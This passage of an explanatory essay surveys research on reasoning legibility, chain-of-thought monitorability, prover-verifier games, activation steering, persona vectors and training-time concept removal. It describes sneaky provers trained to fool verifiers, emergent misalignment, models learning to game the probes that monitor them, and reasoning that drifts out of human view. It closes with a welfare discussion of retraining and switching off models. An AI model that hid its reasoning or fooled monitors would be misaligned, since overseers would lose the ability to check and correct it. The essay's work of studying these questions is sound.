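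The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, peaks and then falls. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on questions about what other people believe, models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. This could be because hard questions produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, but capping the length also helped, which suggests that some of the extra reasoning did harm.

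In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which written reasoning does harm. They cut off each chain of thought after every step and made the model answer from what it had written so far. Often the model could already answer correctly, but further reasoning led it to a wrong answer. R1-VL, a small model that reasons about images, solved 26.2 percent of the problems in the MathVerse set with no written reasoning and 52.8 percent with all of it. It would have scored 68.5 percent if someone had stopped it at the first point where its answer was right.

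That last figure is too high, because only someone who knows the answer can stop there, and the method counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed afresh among four options at each of ten steps would pick the right one at least once 94 percent of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost correct answers more often on questions without options (24 percent) than on multiple choice (11 percent), where luck should matter more. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the 68.5 percent is luck. They attributed most of the failures to faulty logic and misread images, and few to calculation errors.

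### What written steps add, and what they leave out

R1-VL's score doubled when it reasoned in words, and improvement is the more usual result. Liu and colleagues cite a large comparison by Sprague and colleagues in which most of the gains from chain of thought came in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it must produce a word. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use all its layers again to continue from there. Reasoning added about one point or less on the diagram questions in Caldarella and colleagues' tests, where there was less to work out.

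Words still carry less information than a model's activations can. At the end of each step, an ordinary model reduces its activations to a single token from its vocabulary. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, chooses from 50,257 tokens, so each choice carries at most about 16 bits, while the activations behind it are a list of 768 numbers. If this reduction loses something useful, a model that skips it should do better.

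Hao and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method called Coconut. They trained GPT-2 to feed its final activations back in as the next input, so that it reasoned in continuous vectors and used words only for the answer. Accuracy rose from 77.5 percent with written steps to 97.0 percent with vectors on logic puzzles that required a search through many possible chains of inference, but fell from 42.9 to 34.1 percent on school arithmetic problems. The lower arithmetic score was still about twice the 16.5 percent the model reached with no intermediate steps.

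A plausible reason for the difference is that a word commits the model to one branch of the search, while a vector can represent several possible next steps at once. Arithmetic rarely needs this, because the next step is usually clear and a written number is exact. The model's skill at reasoning in vectors also depended on written reasoning. The researchers began training with written steps and gradually replaced them with vectors, and training that skipped the written stage brought almost no benefit.

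These results show that forcing a small model to reason in words can make it perform worse on some problems. They don't show how much a large model loses, since it has many more layers to work in before it must choose a word. The answer matters to people who monitor models. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list a switch to reasoning without words among the ways developers could lose the ability to read what a model is doing.

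### A game between a prover and a checker

When a model writes for someone else, the reader must also be able to tell whether the answer is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and later in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training continued.

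The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier scores each solution on how convincing it is. The prover plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that score highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do. Without the sneaky role, the prover could learn tricks that raise its scores whether or not the answer is right.

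An ideal outcome would meet two conditions, which they took from the theory of mathematical proof systems:

- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: on every problem, the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

No real network meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers aimed for a high acceptance rate and a verifier that is hard to fool. In each round of training, they trained a fresh verifier on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from all earlier provers, then trained a fresh prover against it.

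The reward that worked best depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others for the same problem. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of its group. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1, whatever the answer. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the answer suits the prover's role and −V′ when it doesn't. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5:

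| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very convincing | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right, convincing | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets the same penalty for the third solution as for the fourth, although the third is correct. A physician is in the same position if his hospital accepts only the diagnoses he can justify. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well, perhaps because the two roles developed different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

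With the better reward, the verifiers became harder to fool from round to round. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they could judge the model's solutions from before this training, and the helpful prover's solutions were correct much more often. It was surprising that training against a small model helped people at all. But the verifier had to be weaker than the prover by the right amount. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

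### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the prover that wrote for the checker at about 60 percent, compared with about 80 percent for the one trained only to be correct. This loss, called the legibility tax, is about one problem in five, which is large for school-level problems. It is the most direct measurement of how much accuracy a model can lose when its reasoning must be checkable.

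Much of the loss may come from how the game was set up. The same weights played both the helpful and the sneaky role, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, as the sneaky role was learning to get answers wrong. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that sharing the weights caused this drop. The same text also had to serve as both the model's working and its proof. A mathematician who had to find every theorem by writing a finished, publishable argument would find fewer theorems, without being any worse at mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues make a similar point, and suggest letting one model solve the problem without having to make its work readable, and having a second turn the result into something readable.

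Kim and Lee built that arrangement. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it alone. A separate translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions for a small verifier. It plays a faithful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it must argue for a wrong one. When the solver itself is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for being convincing. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

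| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One model playing the original game | 22.3% |

The second and third rows differ by only one problem, so on these figures the tax has vanished. But the translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it, so a drop in accuracy would be surprising. It matters more whether the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They do report that the translations became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the second round's verifier than the first round's.

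The 22.3 percent is also a poor measure of the tax. The models were small and old (the prover had 7 billion weights and the verifier 1.5 billion), and the researchers had changed several details of the original game. They add that their single prover could not reason privately before writing its proof, which may have hurt it as much as the combined goals did.

One of their examples shows how far a translation can be from a proof. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator writes down the 42 books, calculates 3 × 42 = 126, and then answers 168 without showing the addition. At the same stage, the sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. The two texts differ in little except the final number, and both lack the addition that would show a reader which answer is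 right. This is only one example, and a reader can supply the sum, but on a harder problem the missing step might be the hard part.

"Faithful" here means only that the translator's answer matches the solver's. A proof can be checkable without describing how the answer was found. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's textbook account of carrying the 1 didn't describe how it had added. This doesn't matter to an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will stand, because she only needs a calculation she can check. But a proof written afterwards by a different model doesn't show whether the first model is hiding its reasons.

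Kirchner and colleagues also limit their method to subjects in which words can justify an answer, and give recognising faces as a case where they can't. A translator could describe the nose and the chin, but the line-up experiments suggest that the description would include little of what the recogniser used. An institution that acted only on checkable answers would have to give up this skill or make an exception for it. A long record of correct identifications would be a reasonable ground for the exception, and the record can be checked without an explanation of how the recogniser identifies faces.

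### Buying readable reasoning with computation

Another way to get reasoning that people can follow is to use a smaller model and let it think for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well one model could predict another's behaviour from the text it wrote, such as whether it had used a hint or cheated on a task. The researchers trained a family of models whose initial training computation varied by a factor of a hundred. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A large network can do more of its work in its activations before writing each word, so less has to appear in the text.

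This takes extra computation every time someone uses the model, and usually reduces ability slightly. OpenAI calls this the monitorability tax. Unlike with the legibility tax, nobody has to reward the model for being readable, so its reasoning can stay in whatever form works best. The researchers measured ability only on mathematics, science and coding problems, and trained each model just once.

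Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, might undo this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the usual reward, which depends only on the final answer, favours any text that helps produce correct answers, even if the text isn't a valid argument for them. But in two of its large training runs, OpenAI found that monitorability rose at first and then hardly changed. Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had a model grade the reasoning behind five reasoning models' correct answers to hard questions. The five scored between 97 and nearly 100 percent for being understandable, and between 95 and 99 percent for including every step a reader would need.

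Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models through 800 steps of such training. They scored monitorability from 0 to 1 by multiplying two rates: how often a monitor noticed that a planted hint had influenced the answer, and how often it correctly found no influence. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data, and then mostly levelled off. Training models to follow detailed instructions helped most. Models that became better at their tasks did not reliably become easier or harder to monitor. The gains coincided with narrower, more predictable responses and closer attention to the question. The answers did not come to depend more on the written reasoning, so a higher score does not prove that the text shows how the model reached its answer.

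Weaker readers may fare worse. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and tested whether they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models and three sets of questions, more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the three most accurate, ranked first, and the overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which is too weak to mean much with so few models. A good reasoner that leaves out easy steps would also do badly on this test, although an expert might find its reasoning clear.

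Sullivan and Koller (2026) take the gloomiest view. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, they prove that rewarding correct answers sets no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language, whereas training it to imitate fixed examples does. The result is correct, and it makes precise what others had suspected, that a reward that doesn't depend on wording does nothing to preserve it. The proof shows that such training allows unlimited drift, but not that it will cause any.

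They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable at the frontier without losing performance. The proof depends on how they define drift. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when a model rarely produces something that people produce often, and they apply it to the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10 percent of the time and a model gets it wrong with probability ε, while its written reasoning stays exactly as human as before. Its drift is then

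0.9 ln(0.9/(1 − ε)) + 0.1 ln(0.1/ε)

This is about 0.14 when ε is one in a hundred and 1.06 when ε is one in a million, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The model counts as drifting simply because it no longer makes human mistakes.

Sullivan and Koller address this point by arguing that if human reasoning leads to a wrong answer and the model writes the same reasoning before a right one, the words must have changed their meaning. But the model could write only the sound kind of human reasoning. A reader would find that easier to follow, and it would still be drift under their definition. So the theorem doesn't show that clear reasoning reduces accuracy, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that it doesn't establish how much drift any practical task requires.

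The experiments they cite are better evidence for their worry. When the developers of DeepSeek-R1 penalised a model for switching between English and Chinese in its reasoning, the text became more readable but performance fell. Jose (2025) found passages in the reasoning of leading models that looked like nonsense, but deleting them made the models' answers considerably worse, so the passages evidently helped. Nobody has shown whether a model could have done the same thing in plain English with more words, in which case the loss would be one of computation, or whether some of it has no English equivalent.

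## When does reading a network turn into remaking it?

The German foresters' tables did no damage until someone replanted the forest to fit them. In his Cato Unbound essay, Scott calls this "a kind of fiscal Heisenberg principle", meaning that a measurement can alter what it measures once officials have the power to act on it. Engineers who have read a network can also act on what they found, by changing its activations while it runs, changing what it learns in further training, or editing its weights directly. Any of these changes can remove something the engineers did not record.

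### Pushing the activations

Steering means adding a feature's direction to a network's activations while it runs, or subtracting it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, describes a common way to find the direction. Engineers collect pairs of answers that differ in one trait, such as flattery, and record the activations for the answer that shows the trait (h⁺) and the one that doesn't (h⁻). The direction v is the average difference between them:

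v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The weights stay the same, so setting α to zero restores the original network at once.

Superposition is one reason to expect side effects. In the earlier layer with three features and two neurons, the directions were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose no feature is on, and an engineer subtracts the first direction to keep feature 1 off. The activations become (−1, 0). A reading along either of the other directions now gives 0.5, so the next layer receives a false signal that features 2 and 3 are both half on. Directions in a large model overlap much less, but a large change along one of them still alters the readings along thousands of others.

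Anthropic ran an early test of these harms, *Evaluating Feature Steering*, in October 2024. Its researchers steered a Claude model with 29 features related to social bias, and ran two tests of bias and two of general ability for each feature. They called the results mixed. Within a "sweet spot" of moderate strengths, steering changed the model's answers without much harm to its abilities, but stronger steering damaged them.

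*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar problem in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Strengthening its refusal features made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. Refusals don't explain the lower scores, because the model refused none of the test questions. Steering an unrelated feature lowered the scores in much the same way, so much of the loss seems to come from disturbing the activations at all, whichever feature is steered. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) also found that feature steering substantially degraded performance, even when it controlled the target behaviour.

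### Three protected tests and one unprotected one

Raj tried to limit the damage in advance. The experiment used four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination (stating invented facts). For each behaviour, Raj looked for the strongest steering that kept scores on MMLU (57 academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (everyday events) within a fixed distance of their original values. With a limit of 3 percentage points, Raj found a usable setting in 55 of 56 cases, and 44 of these stayed within the limit on fresh questions.

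Raj then tested the steered models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems not used to choose the settings. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. The evidence about any single setting is weak, because Raj used only 64 problems and the fall was clearly more than chance in just 14 of the 56 cases. The average is stronger evidence, although every setting was tested on the same 64 problems. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and their loss rose by about 0.06.

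A developer who checked only the three protected tests would have approved most of these settings, just as the treasury approved of the spruce. This is the clearest case so far in which reading a network led to the loss of a skill nobody had listed.

Even the intended change did not always occur outside the test that Raj used to choose it. When the models wrote free-form answers instead of picking between two options, both adding and subtracting the hallucination direction raised the average hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. With some settings, one of the models occasionally failed to stop writing.

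### Is the damage inevitable?

The losses vary too much for a single figure to cover them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method largely preserved the abilities of a 70-billion-weight Llama model when steering it towards compassion, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when steering it towards honesty. The method was supposed to correct activations on the dishonest side of a boundary, but neutral text also fell on that side, so the method kept correcting text that had nothing wrong with it.

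*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a gentler method called capping, which changes activations only when they pass a limit along one direction. Capping reduced harmful responses to manipulative prompts by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic, emotional intelligence and following instructions. The researchers chose the setting partly by its scores on the same four tests, which biases the result in capping's favor. Still, arithmetic was one of the four, so a loss like Raj's is not inevitable.

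Side effects may also be predictable. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Many of the effects were lopsided. Steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23 percent of these effects, so simple overlap, as in the three-feature layer, plays only a small part. But the paper's method could rank the side effects before anyone steered the model, and predict which behaviours would strengthen or weaken.

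### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can produce one from just a description of the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the technique in *Persona Vectors* (2025) and compared two ways of suppressing a trait that a model would otherwise learn from its training examples. Subtracting the vector during use worked but tended to lower the model's MMLU score. Adding it during training, which they called preventative steering, largely preserved the score.

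It sounds backwards to add an unwanted trait during training. Suppose the examples show the trait at strength 1. Training pushes the total strength towards 1, and this total is the part that the weights produce, a, plus the part that the engineer adds, α:

a + α ≈ 1

If α is 0, the weights have to learn the whole trait. If α is 1, they have nothing left to learn, and the trait disappears when the engineer removes the vector after training. Real networks don't follow this sum exactly, but the same idea applies.

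Chen and Andy Arditi then tested what else the method removes, in *follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught a 7-billion-weight model 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6 to 93 percent, but it also hallucinated more. They then steered against hallucination until it returned to its original level. Steering during use left the model with only 37 percent of the new facts and lowered its MMLU score, while steering during training left it with 79 percent and did not change that score.

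Preventative steering was clearly better, but it still lost about 140 of the 1,000 facts, even though the MMLU score did not change. Chen and Arditi suggest that learning facts and inventing them might be connected because a true statement that is new to a model looks much like a false one. Training on new facts can therefore teach the model to state things it is uncertain about. If so, the hallucination vector includes some of the model's tendency to say anything unfamiliar, and suppressing the vector removes true answers along with invented ones.

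Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found larger changes that also didn't show up in MMLU scores. They applied preventative steering to three models, and varying its strength never changed a model's MMLU score by more than 2.1 points. But when they steered against hallucination, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61 to 22 percent in one model and from 91 to 6 percent in another. The models still hallucinated in at least 70 percent of the test answers, so the hallucination vector affected refusal more than hallucination itself.

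That side effect was welcome, and it may partly have restored refusals that training on hallucinated answers had apparently weakened. But when the largest model was steered against flattery, its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 percent on one test, though it did not rise on the other two. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### Deleting a concept during training

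Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations while a model is learning a new task. If u is the concept's direction, with length 1, each list of activations becomes

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The term h·u is the strength of the concept in h, so h′ contains none of it. The model has to learn the task without using it, and engineers stop deleting the concept when training ends.

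A standard test case is a model that learns to write insecure code. Such a model often starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to prevent this in a 32-billion-weight model. Writing insecure code is an odd skill to preserve, but testing for it shows how much of the intended skill each method keeps.

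| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code written |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | not reported | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, main directions of variation | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added 54 points of skill. The two kinds of ablation kept 83 and 88 percent of that gain, and GRASP, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method, kept 97 percent.

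They argue that ablating the concept is too aggressive because the model may have a legitimate use for it. Their method leaves the concept in the activations and stops training from making the model rely on it more. They first fine-tune a copy in the ordinary way and find the dominant pattern in how its weights changed. Then they discard the copy and train again, removing that pattern from every update.

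These comparisons cover the trained task and the unwanted behaviour, but not unrelated skills. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) also tests an unrelated skill, coding, using the HumanEval benchmark. Setting a few features to zero during fine-tuning eliminated a model's unwanted habit and modestly lowered its HumanEval score. Setting the same features to zero only during use left the habit at 88 percent, apparently because other parts of the network could also produce it.

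Ordinary training can do more harm than training guided by a reading of the network. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The quality of its financial answers fell from 1.69 to 0.77 out of 5, and its answers on unrelated political topics shifted to the right. Training with GRASP, which uses such a reading, more than halved the political shift and left quality at 0.99.

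Engineers can also edit the weights directly, as in the experiment that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Barez and colleagues report that early editing methods substantially damaged models' general ability, and that newer methods do much less damage. The damage therefore came at least partly from crude methods.

### Training on what a reader finds

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used readings of activations in Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 as the model's reward. They trained small programs called probes to estimate from the activations whether a factual claim was invented, and whether the model's attempt to correct or withdraw it had succeeded. They then trained the model to correct its own claims, using the probes' estimates to set its rewards.

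The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of the improvement came from finding doubtful claims and inserting corrections as the model wrote, and the retrained model alone accounted for only 10 points. Prasad and colleagues checked unrelated skills more widely than most, using ten standard tests. The MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent, and the other nine scores moved by 1 point or less. The model also made about as many factual claims per answer as before, so the drop in hallucinations was not simply the result of making fewer claims.

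A model trained against a tool that reads its internals may learn to score well on that tool without changing the behaviour the tool is meant to detect. To avoid this, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used readings to choose which lessons a model should take from its training examples. They used sparse autoencoder features to compare the preferred and rejected answers in a public collection. The differences between the two kinds of answer accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how features changed when a model trained on the collection. They could therefore predict well from the data what ordinary training would do, including making the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

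To block an unwanted lesson, they reduced the reward for any answer that showed it:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly the unwanted feature appears, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty often worked with little loss of general accuracy. But penalizing one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced other kinds too, such as tables and emoji. Flattery was harder to remove, because the model already flattered people before this stage and the data contained little about it. Increasing λ further hardly reduced the flattery and eventually lowered general accuracy.

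They also found that a reading of a network can go out of date once someone uses it to retrain the network. After they trained models while steering them towards refusal, the original refusal direction had less effect. Measuring the direction again in the retrained model only partly solved the problem. An engineer who retrains a network may therefore be misled by measurements made beforehand.

### Scott's conditions for disaster

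These experiments fit Scott's account of slow damage better than his account of catastrophe, which needs all four of his conditions. One condition, simplification, is clearly present, since a single direction labelled "honesty" stands for a great many habits. Another, high-modernist confidence, is harder to find, at least in published research. Anthropic called its results mixed, and Raj looked for damage, as did Tang and colleagues. A developer who approved a change merely because its MMLU score held steady would be showing something like that confidence.

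A developer's power over a network is more complete than any state's power over its peasants. Florence tried to register its people and their wealth in 1427, and Scott says the attempt failed largely because residents dragged their feet. An engineer who changes a network's weights meets no comparable resistance. The nearest thing to civil society is the model's users, who can complain, move to a competitor or, if the weights are public, keep running the old version. But a company that runs the model on its own computers can change it without telling them.

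So the conditions for a catastrophe are only partly present, but Raj's arithmetic scores show that slow damage needs much less.

### What a backup can and cannot restore

Engineers who kept the old weights can undo this damage far more easily than foresters could, but they still have to notice that something is missing.

A test can easily miss a rare skill. If only one request in 10,000 depends on the skill, a test of 1,500 randomly chosen requests has about a 14 percent chance of including even one that does. A million requests from real users would include about 100, but someone would still have to recognise which of the two versions of the network gave the better answers.

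Engineers can look for changes without first listing every skill. Prasad and colleagues compared the probabilities that the old and new versions of their model gave to each word. They hoped the two would differ mainly on unsupported claims, but the difference there was only 10 to 20 percent larger than on supported ones, and it varied considerably between training runs. The retraining had therefore changed the model's predictions almost as much on the supported claims, where they wanted it left alone. This doesn't mean that the model got worse there, but engineers can use the comparison to decide where to check, which they couldn't do with the standard test scores.

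Restoring a backup also discards more training as time passes. If a developer removes a skill in March and discovers the loss in September, the March weights lack everything the model has learned since. The developer can keep the later improvements, recover the old skill, or repeat six months of training to get both. Designs like Steerling-8B, in which Madsen and colleagues made named concepts adjustable, avoid part of this problem because users can correct some behaviour without retraining.

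### Whose loss is it?

Scott's peasants lost their independence as well as their harvests. When a network loses a skill, the people who used that skill are clearly worse off, and they usually had no say in the change. A translator might rely on a model for a dialect that no test covers, then find that it no longer helps. It is much less clear whether the network itself can be worse off.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims take that possibility seriously in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). They point out that many safety measures would raise serious ethical questions about surveillance, alteration and constraint if applied to humans. If an AI system has interests, similar questions may arise about how developers treat it. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare, and recommend looking for measures that serve both.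 Their argument requires only a real possibility that some AI systems have interests now or will before long.

On this view, reading a network could wrong it in the same way that reading a person's diary wrongs them, even though reading leaves every skill intact. The comparison may not hold, since a network may have no interest in privacy, and reading it might be the best way to discover that it is in distress. Steering and retraining raise the more serious question, because they can change what a system values as well as what it can do.

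Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, holds that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, however convincingly they talk about feelings. In his August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned that people would mistake the appearance of consciousness for the real thing and start campaigning for AI rights. He thinks this would distract from the welfare of people and animals, who certainly can suffer.

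A model's own words can't settle the disagreement. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably learned its textbook account of addition from human writing, and a model could learn in the same way to say that it minds being altered, which supports Suleyman's caution. But developers can also train a model to say that it doesn't mind, so its denials are equally weak evidence. The disagreement depends on what consciousness requires and whether a being without it can have interests, and none of the steering experiments was designed to answer either question.

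If Suleyman is right, a lost skill matters only for its effects on people and animals. Removing a model's ability to help with weapons would then be a pure gain, provided the model lost nothing useful along with it. Restoring the old weights would also fully repair the loss of a skill, except for any harm its absence had already done to people.

If a network has interests, test scores are a poor guide to its losses. It might lose a skill that never mattered to it, or keep every skill and lose the ability to refuse. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, refusals changed greatly while MMLU scores barely moved. A peasant's output might likewise hold up after he had lost the power to say no. A backup would not clearly make up for the loss either. Restoring the old weights would bring back the earlier version, but it might do nothing for the altered one, which the developer would then switch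 off.
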